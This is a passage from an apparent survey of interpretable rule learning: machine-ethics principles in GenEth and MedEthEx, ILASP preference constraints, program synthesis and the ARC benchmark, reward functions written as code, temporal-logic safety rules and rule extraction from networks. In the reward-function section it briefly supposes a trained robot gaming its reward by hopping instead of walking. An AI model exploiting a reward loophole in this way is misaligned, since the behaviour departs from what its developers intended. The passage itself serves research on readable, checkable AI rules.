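The fault also interferes with sorting possible actions, which is how Anderson and Anderson want a machine to use the learned principle. They describe the resulting order as transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This fails for three actions that score −1, 0 and 1 on autonomy and are otherwise alike. The first counts as at least as good as the second, and the second as at least as good as the third, but the first does not count as at least as good as the third. A sorting program could therefore return different orders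 depending on which pairs it compared.

More cases don't necessarily remove the problem. After six driving cases and two more duties, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people, GenEth's principle has five clauses. Each action in the autonomy example still counts as preferable to the other. The same happens in a far more serious case, where one manoeuvre keeps the car in its lane and hits a pedestrian, and the other leaves the lane and misses the pedestrian. The first is preferable because one clause is satisfied whenever an action is at least one point better at staying in lane, whatever else happens. The second is preferable because another clause is satisfied whenever an action is at least one point better at preventing harm.

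Anderson and Anderson say that a principle learned from so few cases cannot cover everything, and their program suggests what kind of case to add next. A reader can also find these faults with pencil and paper, which is an advantage over a reward model. But the principle looks sensible on first reading, and Anderson and Anderson summarize it in plain words without mentioning either fault.

MedEthEx has the same weakness. Under clause 2, an action counts as preferable even if it is one point worse on all three duties. This weakness does not show in any of the 18 medical cases, because the autonomy scores always differ by at least two points. Anderson and colleagues planned to try the rule on other dilemmas with the same duties, where smaller differences might occur.

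One set of weights gives the right answer in all six driving cases without separate clauses: 1 for preventing a collision, 2 for staying in lane, 1 for autonomy, 1 for the speed limit and 3 for preventing harm. These weights also rank the actions in the autonomy example correctly, and a ranking by weighted totals is always transitive. But neither clauses nor weights can recover a priority that no example shows. The six cases would fit equally well if preventing harm had a weight of 1.5, and then staying in lane could outweigh preventing harm to the pedestrian.

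GenEth has a useful way to handle gaps in its vocabulary. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to name a feature that distinguishes the cases or widen a scale. For the third driving case, in which the driver is speeding to a hospital, the ethicist had to add the duties about speed and harm. The fourth case required scores from −2 to 2, where −1 to 1 had been enough before.

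### What five ethicists thought

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. They wrote 28 multiple-choice questions in four areas: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists each answered all 28 questions. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's, and on each question a majority of the ethicists gave the same answer as the system.

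This evidence is weaker than it seems. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on all 28 questions. The other four agreed on 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from. The learning method guarantees the intended answer on those, so there the test only measures whether other ethicists agree with the people who trained the system. In the driving section, six of the eight questions were the training cases. Of the two new ones, one was about a driver slightly over the speed limit and the other was a variant of an earlier case about a bale of hay.

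Disagreement was greatest over refused treatments, the subject of MedEthEx. Anderson and colleagues had written that a system can learn a principle only to the extent that experts agree, and Anderson and Anderson add that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. This limit is reasonable for a machine that can hand the decision to a person. But an assistant choosing between two routes has to pick one, and only its user's preferences matter there, so it doesn't need experts to agree.

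### Ranking by penalties

The second route avoids rules about pairs. *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2015) extended a learner called ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) to learn preferences. In answer set programming, each answer set can represent one complete solution, such as a journey or a timetable. A hard constraint removes solutions, while a weak constraint keeps them all but adds a penalty to each one that meets its condition.

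Each weak constraint has a weight, which is the size of the penalty, and a priority level. The program first compares the total penalties at the highest level. It considers a lower level only if the totals at all higher levels are equal.

In their tutorial, Law and colleagues give three weak constraints for a traveller. The one about buses reads:

`:~ leg_mode(L,bus). [1@2, L]`

The symbol `:~` marks a weak constraint. In the brackets, the weight comes before the `@` and the level after it, so each leg `L` of the journey that uses a bus adds a penalty of 1 at level 2. A more important constraint adds 1 at level 3 for each leg that involves walking through an area with a crime rating above 4. The least important one adds the distance walked at level 1. Together they rank four journeys as follows:

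| Journey | Dangerous walks (level 3) | Buses (level 2) | Distance walked (level 1) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk 500, then take a bus | 0 | 1 | 500 | 1 |
| Take a bus, then walk 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Take two buses | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Take a bus, then walk 1,000 through a dangerous area | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 4 |

A higher level always takes priority over a lower one, so this traveller would walk any distance to avoid a second bus. Someone who finds that implausible can put buses and distance on the same level and give each bus a weight of 1,000. The two-bus journey then has a penalty of 2,000 and is preferred to the one with the long walk, which has a penalty of 3,000.

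Because the totals are numbers, this kind of ranking can't run in a circle or place each of two actions above the other. It can also express the MedEthEx principle, which simple weights on the duty scores could not. Written by hand, the principle needs three weak constraints:

`:~ try_again, fully_autonomous. [1@3]`

`:~ accept, serious_loss. [1@2]`

`:~ try_again. [1@1]`

Here `serious_loss` means that accepting the refusal would lead to any harm or a severe loss of benefit. These constraints give the same answer as the learned clauses in all 18 cases. They work because conditions such as `fully_autonomous` mark the thresholds that matter, so someone must define those conditions first.

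### Brave and cautious comparisons

ILASP learns weak constraints from ordering examples, which are pairs of descriptions where the user prefers the first to the second. The descriptions may be partial, so each can fit several solutions. A brave ordering requires at least one pair of solutions that fit the descriptions to be ranked in the stated order, while a cautious ordering requires this of every such pair.

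Law and colleagues illustrate this with a schedule of two days and two interview slots per day. They consider three weak constraints with the same condition, `assign(D,S)`, which means that slot `S` on day `D` is in use. The constraints also have the same weight and level, and differ only in the letters that follow. These letters determine which penalties the program counts separately:

| Ending | What it counts | Two interviews on Monday | One interview on each day |
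|---|---|---|---|
| `[1@1]` | Whether there are any interviews | 1 | 1 |
| `[1@1, D]` | Days in use | 1 | 2 |
| `[1@1, D, S]` | Interviews | 2 | 2 |

Suppose an academic prefers "both Monday slots and nothing on Tuesday" to "the first slot on each day". The second description doesn't specify the other two slots, so it fits four schedules, with two, three or four interviews. Counting days satisfies the cautious ordering, because the Monday schedule uses one day and all four alternatives use two. Counting interviews satisfies only the brave ordering, because the Monday schedule is better than the alternatives with three or four interviews but ties with the one that has two. The constraint with no letters satisfies neither ordering.

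The choice between brave and cautious orderings matters when the examples come from people. Someone who has compared two particular schedules has not judged the others that fit the same partial descriptions. If a developer records that comparison as a cautious ordering, the learner will apply it to all of them. The two kinds of ordering are equivalent when both descriptions are complete.

### The interview timetable

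The main example in the paper has three days with three slots each. The first slot on Monday and the second on Wednesday are for interviews for one course, here called course 1, and the other seven slots are for course 2. ILASP receives three comparisons:

- Any timetable that uses only Monday 1, Tuesday 2 and Wednesday 3, or some of these, is better than any that uses both Monday 1 and Monday 2 (cautious).
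- Any timetable that uses only Monday 2 and 3, Tuesday 1 and 3, and Wednesday 3, or some of these, is better than any that fills the whole of Tuesday (cautious).
- Some timetable that uses all seven course 2 slots is better than the one with just Monday 1, Wednesday 1 and Wednesday 3 (brave).

The shortest set of weak constraints that fits is:

`:~ assign(D,S), type(D,S,c1). [1@2, D, S]`

`:~ assign(D,S1), assign(D,S2), neq(S1,S2). [1@1, D, S1, S2]`

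The academic most wants to avoid interviews for course 1 and, after that, to avoid having several interviews on the same day. The third comparison illustrates this order. The academic prefers the timetable with seven interviews because none are for course 1, even though its same-day penalty is 10, compared with 2 for the timetable with three interviews.

Law and colleagues summarise the second constraint as minimising the slots in any one day. It actually counts each pair of interviews on the same day twice, once in each order. Three interviews on one day therefore incur a penalty of 6, the same as two interviews on each of three days. An academic might agree with the summary but object to this trade-off.

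To measure how many comparisons ILASP needs, the researchers used the same timetable and allowed 184 possible weak constraints, which can form over a million sets of at most three. They drew 100 target sets at random, each with one to three constraints, and generated comparisons that agreed with the target. For each target and each number of comparisons, they ran the learner 20 times on different examples. They then checked how often the learned constraints and the target agreed on which timetable was better, across all pairs of the 512 possible timetables.

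Accuracy reached about 90% with around ten comparisons, far fewer than general theory would require for a guarantee. The comparisons specified five to nine of the nine slots. In a further experiment, descriptions that specified around 90% of the slots worked best, and those that specified half or fewer helped little. A cautious ordering of less complete descriptions is more informative because it covers more pairs of timetables, but fewer such orderings are true of the target.

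These results are good, but every target came from the 184 constraints in the learner's hypothesis space, and every comparison was correct. A real academic might care about the length of the lunch break, which none of those constraints covers, or might answer inconsistently. Even at 90% accuracy, the learned ranking gets one pair in ten wrong.

### Ruling out many hypotheses with one counterexample

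The first version of ILASP would have struggled with a space of this size. As Law, Russo and Broda explain in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020), it found every set of rules of a given length that covered all the positive examples but failed on a negative one. It excluded these sets one by one, then looked for a set of the same length that fitted all the examples. If there was none, it moved on to longer sets.

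ILASP2, the version that learns weak constraints, records why each candidate set of rules fails. Suppose it is learning the rules of sudoku, and its current candidate accepts a grid with two 3s in one row. ILASP2 records that grid and excludes every set of rules that would accept it. When learning preferences, it records a pair of solutions that the candidate ranks wrongly, such as two timetables, and excludes every set of constraints that would also fail to order them correctly. Popper, described in the previous section, also learns from failures, but it uses the form of the failed program to decide what to exclude, whereas ILASP2 uses specific solutions that the program got wrong.

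On a sudoku task with 283 possible rules, the first version took 486.2 seconds and found 332,437 failing sets of rules before it reached a correct one. ILASP2 needed nine reasons and took 0.69 seconds, which is about 700 times faster. This task involved no preferences. In tests on timetables, ILASP2 still took longer as the number of examples, days and possible constraints grew.

Later versions reduced the first of these problems. Many examples are redundant because exactly the same programs cover them, so ILASP2i learns from a small set of relevant examples and adds another only when the current program fails on it. On tasks with hundreds of examples, it can be over 100 times faster than ILASP2. But all the versions that Law and colleagues describe write out every possible rule before searching, so they scale poorly to a large vocabulary. A related system, FastLAS, avoids this step, but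 according to *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (Law, 2021), it could not yet learn weak constraints. ILASP's preference learning therefore suits problems with a small, carefully chosen set of predicates, including attempts to describe how a trained neural network ranks its options.

### When comparisons conflict

Someone may prefer the train to the bus, the bus to the car and the car to the train. Law and colleagues prove that if these are cautious orderings, no set of weak constraints can satisfy them all, however large the hypothesis space. The train would need a lower penalty than the bus, the bus than the car, and the car than the train. A cycle of brave orderings can sometimes be satisfied, because a different pair of solutions can satisfy each one.

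Conflicting comparisons can be handled in two ways, which make different assumptions about the person. The first assumes that the comparisons leave something out. For example, the user may have preferred the car to the train on a wet day, when the walk to the station was unpleasant. Later versions of ILASP let people attach a context such as `raining` to an example, so the same two journeys can have one order in the rain and another in dry weather. The same assumption underlies GenEth's requirement for a new feature when two verdicts conflict.

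The other is that one of the comparisons is a mistake. People can give each example a penalty, and ILASP then looks for the program that minimises its own length plus the penalties of the examples it fails to cover. When three comparisons form a circle, it can give up the one with the smallest penalty. Law tested this method on the task of recognising graphs with a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. With enough examples, accuracy stayed well above 90% even when 20% of the labels were wrong.

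That task was synthetic and had a correct definition to recover. When rules are learned from a user's preferences, a comparison that looks like a mistake may be the only evidence of a condition missing from the vocabulary. If ILASP discards that comparison, the learned rules will be shorter and easier to read, but wrong whenever the condition applies. The discarded comparisons are therefore worth showing to the user along with the rules.

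## Program synthesis from examples

In program synthesis, each example pairs an input with the desired output, and the learner searches for a program, in whatever language people choose, that turns each input into its output. ILP is closely related, because a set of logical rules can also run as a program. However, an ILP system usually learns when something is true, such as when an AI should ask first, while a synthesiser usually learns to compute a result, such as the right folder for a file.

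The search can also use information that logical rules don't provide. If the language has types, a synthesiser can discard some programs without running them, such as one that adds a number to a name. It can also run fragments of programs on the examples and keep only one of those that give identical results. This saves a lot of work, although the discarded fragments may behave differently on inputs outside the examples. A neural network can also learn which fragments are worth trying first.

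### FlashFill: storing every program that fits

The clearest example of the classical method is FlashFill, which Gulwani (2011) introduced in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* and Microsoft built into Excel 2013. A user types one or two entries in a column, and FlashFill completes the rest.

Its programs are written in a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one kind of task. In a simplified version of the language, a program joins one or more pieces of text. Each piece is either fixed text or part of the input, which the program finds by counting characters or matching a pattern such as "a run of digits".

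Suppose an assistant files documents by year, and its user has filed INV-2024-031 under "2024" and INV-2025-007 under "2025". After the first example, a program that always answers "2024" would fit. The second example eliminates it, but many programs remain, including these four:

| Program | Folder for INVOICE-2026-112 | Folder for CR7-2026-004 |
|---|---|---|
| "202", then the eighth character | 202- | 2026 |
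| Characters five to eight | ICE- | 2026 |
| The first run of digits | 2026 | 7 |
| The text between the first two hyphens | 2026 | 2026 |

FlashFill stores all the programs that fit an example without listing them. For the output "2024", it builds a graph with five points, one at each end of the text and one in each gap between characters. Ten arrows connect each point to every later one. Each arrow holds all the expressions that produce the text between its two points, so choosing one expression from each arrow along any route from the first point to the last gives a program that fits.

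If each arrow held ten expressions, the graph would store 100 expressions and represent 13,310 programs. For an output of 20 characters, 2,100 expressions would represent about 6 × 10²⁰ programs. FlashFill builds another graph for the second example and intersects the two graphs, which leaves only the programs that fit both examples.

A ranking then determines which program to use. Gulwani's puts simpler programs first. Suppose the assistant prefers programs with fewer pieces, then those that use patterns rather than character counts, and then those with fewer patterns. The first criterion eliminates the program with the fixed "202", and the second eliminates the one that extracts characters five to eight. The third selects the program that extracts the first run of digits, because it uses one pattern, while the program that extracts the text between two hyphens uses two.

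This choice is right for every invoice in the table but puts the credit note CR7-2026-004 in a folder called "7". A third example with a digit in its prefix would have prevented the mistake. Excel shows users the completed column but not the program, so they can discover such a mistake only by spotting a wrong entry.

### DreamCoder: a language that grows

FlashFill uses a hand-written language that only handles text. DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) extends its own language as it solves problems. It starts with basic operations and a collection of tasks, each specified by examples, and then repeats three stages.

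In the first stage, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve the tasks, with a neural network suggesting which operations to try. In the second, it looks for fragments that recur in its solutions and turns them into new functions in its library. If a six-symbol fragment occurs in ten solutions, writing it out each time takes 60 symbols, but defining it once and calling it ten times takes about 16. DreamCoder adds a function when doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. In the third stage, the network trains on the solved tasks and on new tasks that DreamCoder creates by running random programs built from the current library.

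The larger library makes later solutions shorter and therefore easier to find. Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of text-editing problems from a 2017 synthesis competition within ten minutes each. After practising on other text-editing tasks, it solved 79.6%.

Like the invented predicate `new_1`, the new functions have names that don't describe what they do. *LILO* (2023) addresses this by having a language model write a name and a description for each function. This also helped the system solve more tasks, because the language model writing the programs then had information about what each function was for.

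### Language models that write the programs

In most current systems, a language model receives the examples and writes several candidate programs, usually in Python. The system runs each candidate on the examples and returns any wrong outputs to the model, which revises its code. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a commercial version of this loop by the company Poetiq, which also combines the results of several independent runs.

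In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that language models were good at proposing rules but often failed to apply their own rules correctly. Writing the rule as code removes the second problem, because a computer applies it instead of the model.

Running the code on the examples can't decide between two programs that both fit them. If a model proposed "the first run of digits" for the invoices, the program would pass both examples and the loop would stop. In effect, the model's learned tendencies replace FlashFill's ranking. The model tends to write programs that people would write, and it may have learned that document numbers often contain a year. This helps with familiar kinds of tasks, but nobody can read this ranking or adjust it directly.

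Li and Ellis (2024) tested how far these habits carry over in *Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?*, using problems about lists, text, and drawings in a graphics language that is rare in training data. Models without special training did poorly. Training on synthetic problems helped a great deal, but mainly on test problems that resembled the training problems. Letting a model practise on the new kind of problem closed part of this gap. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the measured size of the gap is out of date.

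### Language models paired with ILP

A language model can write logical rules instead of Python. In *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs* (2024), a formal inference engine checked the models' rules and returned the errors to them. The largest models were competitive with a leading inductive logic programming system. They had more trouble with long chains of relations, in which each predicate depends on the next, than with the overall complexity of the rules.

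The other option is to leave the search to an ILP system and use the language model to define the vocabulary. In *Robust Hypothesis Generation* (2025), several language-model agents read raw text, define the predicates and the permitted forms of rule, and translate the text into facts. An ILP solver then learns the rules. This addresses the main complaint about the robot and driving systems described earlier, that people had to design all the predicates by hand.

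For the office assistant, a language model could propose `irreversible` from descriptions of the six actions and decide which of them have that property. The solver would guarantee that the final rule fits those facts, but not that the facts are true. If the model marks a permanent deletion as reversible, the rule `ask_first(A) :- irreversible(A), unrequested(A)` won't require the assistant to ask before deleting. Anyone checking such a system therefore has to check the model's facts as well as the rule.

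### The ARC puzzles

The best-known test of learning a rule from a few examples is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. Each puzzle's rule is different and uses ideas that nearly everyone shares, such as movement, counting and sameness. According to *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, a solver gets two guesses at the output for each test grid, and one must match exactly.

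The second version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) explains that the designers removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. People took a median of 2.3 minutes per attempt.

On the original puzzles, the loop of writing and testing code already worked fairly well in 2024. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports a score of 53.6% for the engineer Jeremy Berman, whose method was inspired by genetic algorithms. A model wrote many Python functions, and those that did best on the examples became the starting point for the next round. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, who won second place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, trained a language model on records of its own searches and reached 52%.

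Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, describes three months of work to extend Pourcel and colleagues' method to the much harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ended with a score of 1.67%. By November 2025, Poetiq's loop had reached 54% at $30.57 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). The previous best system, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 45% at $77.16. A month later, The Decoder reports, Poetiq scored 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 each by switching to a newer model, GPT-5.2, without any special training. Trelis and Poetiq used the same kind of loop, and much of the difference among their scores probably came from the models inside it.

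### AlexNot and the leading models

Case and Danger took the opposite approach in 2026 and built AlexNot without a neural network. It searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle, so it penalises both errors and complexity. It alters and recombines candidate programs over many rounds, and hand-written pattern-matchers for ideas such as movement guide the search. AlexNot returns a range of programs with different probabilities instead of a single answer, and people can read every step.

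AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. That is over 5,000 times cheaper than the leading entries in the 2025 contest and roughly 870,000 times cheaper than Poetiq's 54%. The latest scores are far higher:

| System | Date | Puzzle set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 2026 | public | 13.33% |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | November 2025 | private | 24.0% |
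| Yi-Chia Chen, winner of the 2026 contest | December 2026 | private | 91.25% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | semi-private | 93.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | semi-private | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | semi-private | 95.8% |

The three commercial models' scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and Chen's comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Anyone can study the public puzzles while building a system, but the other two sets are hidden, so AlexNot might score lower on a hidden set. Case and Danger compare AlexNot's score with the third-best private score of 2025, 12.6%, but that score came from puzzles the contestants had never seen.

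AlexNot did help on hidden puzzles when Case and Danger paired it with NVARC, a neural system. The pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC had won the previous year's contest with 24.0%, which suggests that the two systems solve partly different puzzles. Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that symbolic reasoning can add something to neural systems that is readable and takes little computation, but they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

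A high ARC score doesn't require a written rule, because the test only checks the output grid. Systems that do write rules need not write them as code. Berman took first place again in 2025 after replacing Python programs with instructions in English, as he explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. The leading models' scores therefore show whether AI can generalise from a few examples of this kind, but not whether it can tell people which rule it used.

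### Learning the rules of a game

The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, comes closer to the problem of behaviour. It consists of small games with no stated rules or goals, so a player has to experiment to find out what each action does.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a system in which a language model writes a game's rules as an executable program that predicts what each action will do. The model revises the program when a prediction is wrong, and plans its moves by running the current version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. Games that went badly were retried with a more powerful setting, and the better result counted, but this can hardly explain a gap of 82 points.

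*Inducing game rules from varying quality game play* (Flynn, 2020) cites an earlier finding that the best ILP systems, on a similar task, recovered only about 40% of the rules of a range of games. The games and the measure of success were different from those used for Schema. The ILP systems' task was also harder in one respect, because they had only recorded moves to learn from, whereas Schema can choose a move to test a doubtful rule.

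More recently, the leading models did very badly at first on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, as Li and Ellis's results would lead one to expect, but only for a few months. According to Zeng and colleagues, the best verified score for a leading model was 0.51% when the games appeared in March 2026, and 7.78% in July. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, though Faisal notes that it did so with an adapter that carries its reasoning from one move to the next, and scored 70.3% in the standard set-up. Better models, better software around them and practice on similar games may all have contributed to the improvement.

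### Policies written as programs

A policy determines an agent's next action in each situation. It is usually a neural network but can also be a program. Such a program can be distilled from a trained network. In *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2020) instead learned programs directly from demonstrations.

The demonstrations came from strategy games played on a grid. A policy is a logical combination of small tests. For example, a policy might choose a square if it is empty and the square below it is not. The learner starts by giving simpler combinations a higher probability, then raises the probability of those that agree with the demonstrated moves.

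A few demonstrations of each game were enough for the programs to play new versions that looked quite different. Neural policies trained on the same games needed 20 to 1,000 times as much data. Part of the programs' advantage came from the small tests, which people had designed to suit games on a grid, whereas a network has to learn from data that neighbouring squares matter.

Newer systems get the program from a language model, which is trained on a great deal of code and needs no special set of tests. For example, ARC Prize awarded its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize of 2026 to Tufa Labs for a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. The code is readable, but the model can write new code for each situation, so someone who has read the program for one game can't be sure what the agent will do in the next.

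### Reward functions written as code

A reward function scores an agent's behaviour during training. Instead of training a neural reward model for this, developers can have a language model write the function as code, for example for a walking robot:

`reward = 2.0 * forward_speed - 0.1 * energy_used - 10.0 * has_fallen`

A reader can see that, at any moment, the penalty for having fallen cancels out the reward for five units of speed. If the trained robot hops instead of walking, a person can tell the language model, which can then add a term for keeping one foot on the ground.

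In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a language model receives a description of the goal and a compact description, in code, of the robot's surroundings. It writes a reward function, which an ordinary learning algorithm uses to train a neural policy. On 13 of 17 tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, the resulting policies did as well as or better than policies trained with reward functions written by experts. People could then watch the robot and ask for changes in plain language.

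*Few-Shot In-Context Preference Learning* (2024) uses comparisons instead. A language model writes several reward functions, the system trains a policy with each one, and a person ranks videos of the results. The model then uses the ranking to write improved functions. In simulated tests, this took orders of magnitude fewer comparisons than training a neural reward model from scratch. In those tests, a program stood in for the person and always ranked the videos by the true reward, which makes the task easier than with real people. Smaller trials with human volunteers also worked.

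The method needs fewer comparisons than a neural reward model because the language model starts with a description of the task and the names of the variables, and uses the comparisons only to correct its first guess. A neural reward model starts without any information about what speed or falling means. The reduction would probably be smaller where no variable captures what people care about, such as whether a robot's gait looks menacing.

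In both systems, a reader can check the code for obvious loopholes. But a neural network still chooses the robot's actions, so the code shows only what the training aimed at, as with the rule-based rewards described earlier.

### Rules about order

Many safety rules concern the order of events. "Never delete a folder before backing it up" can't be checked by looking at the deletion alone. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic: `G` means "always", `F` means "at some point" and `U` means "until". If `a` stands for making a backup and `b` for deleting the folder, the sentence has at least three translations:

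| Formula | Back up, then delete | Do neither | Delete without ever backing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(not b) U a` | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| `((not b) U a) or G(not b)` | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| `(F a) -> ((not b) U a)` | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The first formula requires a backup in every session, even if the agent deletes nothing. The second is what most people would mean. The third forbids deleting before a backup only if a backup happens at some point, so an agent that never makes backups can delete anything. All three forbid deleting first and backing up afterwards. Seeing the differences takes some care, and this example doesn't show whether people manage it in practice.

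Demonstrations normally show only acceptable behaviour, because giving a negative example can mean doing real damage, such as deleting a folder. The formula `true`, which allows everything, fits any set of positive examples, so choosing the shortest formula that fits would always give `true`. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem.

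Roy and colleagues look for a formula that allows as little as possible, within a limit on its length. Without the limit, the best formula would allow only the exact sessions in the examples. Their program starts with the formula `true` and uses a solver to find another that also fits every example but allows less. It repeats this until the solver can't find one.

Suppose the three formulas above were the only candidates. If every demonstration had a backup followed by a deletion, the learner would choose the first formula, because it is the strictest. One more demonstration, in which the user neither backs up nor deletes, would eliminate that formula and leave the second as the strictest. The learner would reject the dangerous third formula in both cases. Preferring strict rules is therefore a sensible default for safety, but it makes the agent treat every habit of the demonstrator as an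 obligation until an example shows otherwise.

To test the method, Roy and colleagues took 12 common patterns of temporal logic, generated 10,000 positive examples from each, and tried to recover the pattern. In five of the 12 cases, the faster of their two programs returned a formula at least as strict as the original. In the other seven, the learned formula allowed some behaviour that the original forbade. The slower program returned a strict enough formula in only three cases. Limits on time and on the length of the sequences compared may explain some of these failures. A safety rule that is too loose is worse than one that is too strict, because it permits harmful actions rather than just blocking harmless ones.

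Roy and colleagues also applied the method to 10,000 recordings of a simulated drone. According to one learned formula, the drone either always glides or never glides. According to another, it always changes its roll angle when it changes its yaw angle. The yaw formula may well reflect how such aircraft turn, but the gliding formula might just be an accident of how the researchers grouped the flights. A developer who turned the gliding formula into a rule would forbid the drone to start its engine after gliding. The researchers did not compare their formulas with a neural policy.

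Other methods take more account of how a demonstrator chooses. As Roy and colleagues explain, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) looked for short formulas that distinguish demonstrations from random behaviour. This comparison helps because avoiding a room is informative only if someone moving at random would often have entered it. However, generating the random behaviour requires a model of the surroundings. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018) similarly looks for the rule that makes the demonstrated behaviour most probable, given what else the demonstrator could have done. In one of its examples, an agent must avoid lava, reach a charging point, and dry off before charging if it gets wet.

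Expert demonstrators seldom show what happens after a mistake, while beginners may never reach the situations in which some rules apply. To test whether the demonstrator's skill matters, Flynn gave three ILP systems recordings of games played at random, games played by a championship-winning program, and a mixture of the two. No kind of play was significantly better overall, though results differed between individual games, and more recordings did not reliably improve accuracy.

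*DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2021) learns a small diagram of the order in which subgoals must be reached. It learns this from an agent's own exploration instead of from demonstrations, then uses the diagram to guide a neural network. On tasks that included the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to fetch a key before opening a door, the guided network needed about a hundredth of the training steps that existing methods did.

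## Extracting rules from trained neural networks

The methods described so far fit a rule directly to people's judgments. A developer can instead use the judgments to train a neural network, such as a reward model or a policy, and then fit a readable rule to what the network does.

Training a network first can turn a small number of judgments into many labelled examples. Suppose the office assistant's user has judged 60 actions. A network trained on them can label any other action, so a rule learner can have 60,000 labelled cases without asking the user again. However, the extra labels contain no new information about the user, and they include any errors the network makes when it generalises from the 60 judgments. If most of the emails that needed permission happened to go out on a Friday, the network may have learned to ask on Fridays, and a rule that copies it well will mention Fridays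 too, which at least lets a reader see the mistake.

### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is the share of cases on which a rule and its network give the same answer, so measuring it requires no human judgment. Agreement with the user is measured separately, by comparing the rule's answers with the user's. A rule can do well on both measures and still be incorrect, because users can be wrong. Suppose a user approved a deletion, wrongly believing that a backup existed, and the network learned to approve such deletions. A rule that approves them has perfect fidelity and agrees with the user, but the files are still lost.

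Suppose the network matches the person on 90 of 100 two-way choices, and the rule matches the network on 90 of the same 100. The rule departs from the network ten times. If all ten departures fall where the network was right, the rule makes ten new mistakes and copies the network's ten, so it matches the person on only 80. If they fall exactly where the network was wrong, each one corrects a mistake, because there is only one other answer to give, and the rule matches the person on all 100. In general:

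rule's agreement with the person = a + f − 1 + 2x

Here *a* is the network's agreement with the person, *f* is the fidelity, and *x* is the share of cases in which the network was wrong and the rule disagreed with it. If the rule's disagreements with the network are independent of the network's mistakes, *x* is 0.01 and the rule matches the person on 82% of cases.

*NN2Rules* (2022) also measures fidelity on only the cases the network gets wrong, because overall fidelity doesn't show how many of the network's mistakes the rules reproduce. Rules with high fidelity on those cases reproduce the mistakes, which helps a developer who is looking for them.

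### Questioning the network: TREPAN

A decision tree is a chart of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. Ordinary tree learners run short of cases as the tree grows. After four even splits, 60 judgments leave fewer than four per branch, too few to choose a fifth question sensibly. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, gets around this by treating the network as an oracle that it can question at any time. As *X-TREPAN* (2015) explains, it works roughly as follows:

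1. The network labels the training cases, replacing whatever labels they had.
2. If too few cases reach a point in the tree, TREPAN makes up more and has the network label them.
3. TREPAN chooses the question that best separates the labels at that point.
4. It next extends the tree wherever doing so raises fidelity most.

A TREPAN question can take the form "are at least two of these three true: irreversible, external, costs money?" Such questions are compact, but *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) notes that they make TREPAN harder to use when there are many features, and several later versions went back to ordinary tests. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) adds that the original TREPAN could only choose between two classes.

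A newer related method, TREPAC, adds a statistical guarantee. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies it to language models in a study of gender bias. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". If the network labels enough cases and the tree disagrees with few enough of those labels, the tree will very probably have a low rate of disagreement with the network on new cases from the same source. The guarantee therefore covers only the tree's fidelity to the network.

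### Distilling a policy: VIPER

Policies pose a further problem. If a tree learns from recordings of a network playing a game, it sees only the situations that the network gets into. One mistake by the tree can lead to a situation that is in none of the recordings, where it has learned nothing. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built their system VIPER on an existing solution called DAGGER. VIPER works in rounds:

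1. In the first round, the network plays. In later rounds, the latest tree plays.
2. VIPER records what the network would have done in each situation that came up, and adds this to a growing collection.
3. It draws a training set from the collection, favouring situations in which a lot depends on the next action.
4. It fits a new tree to that set.

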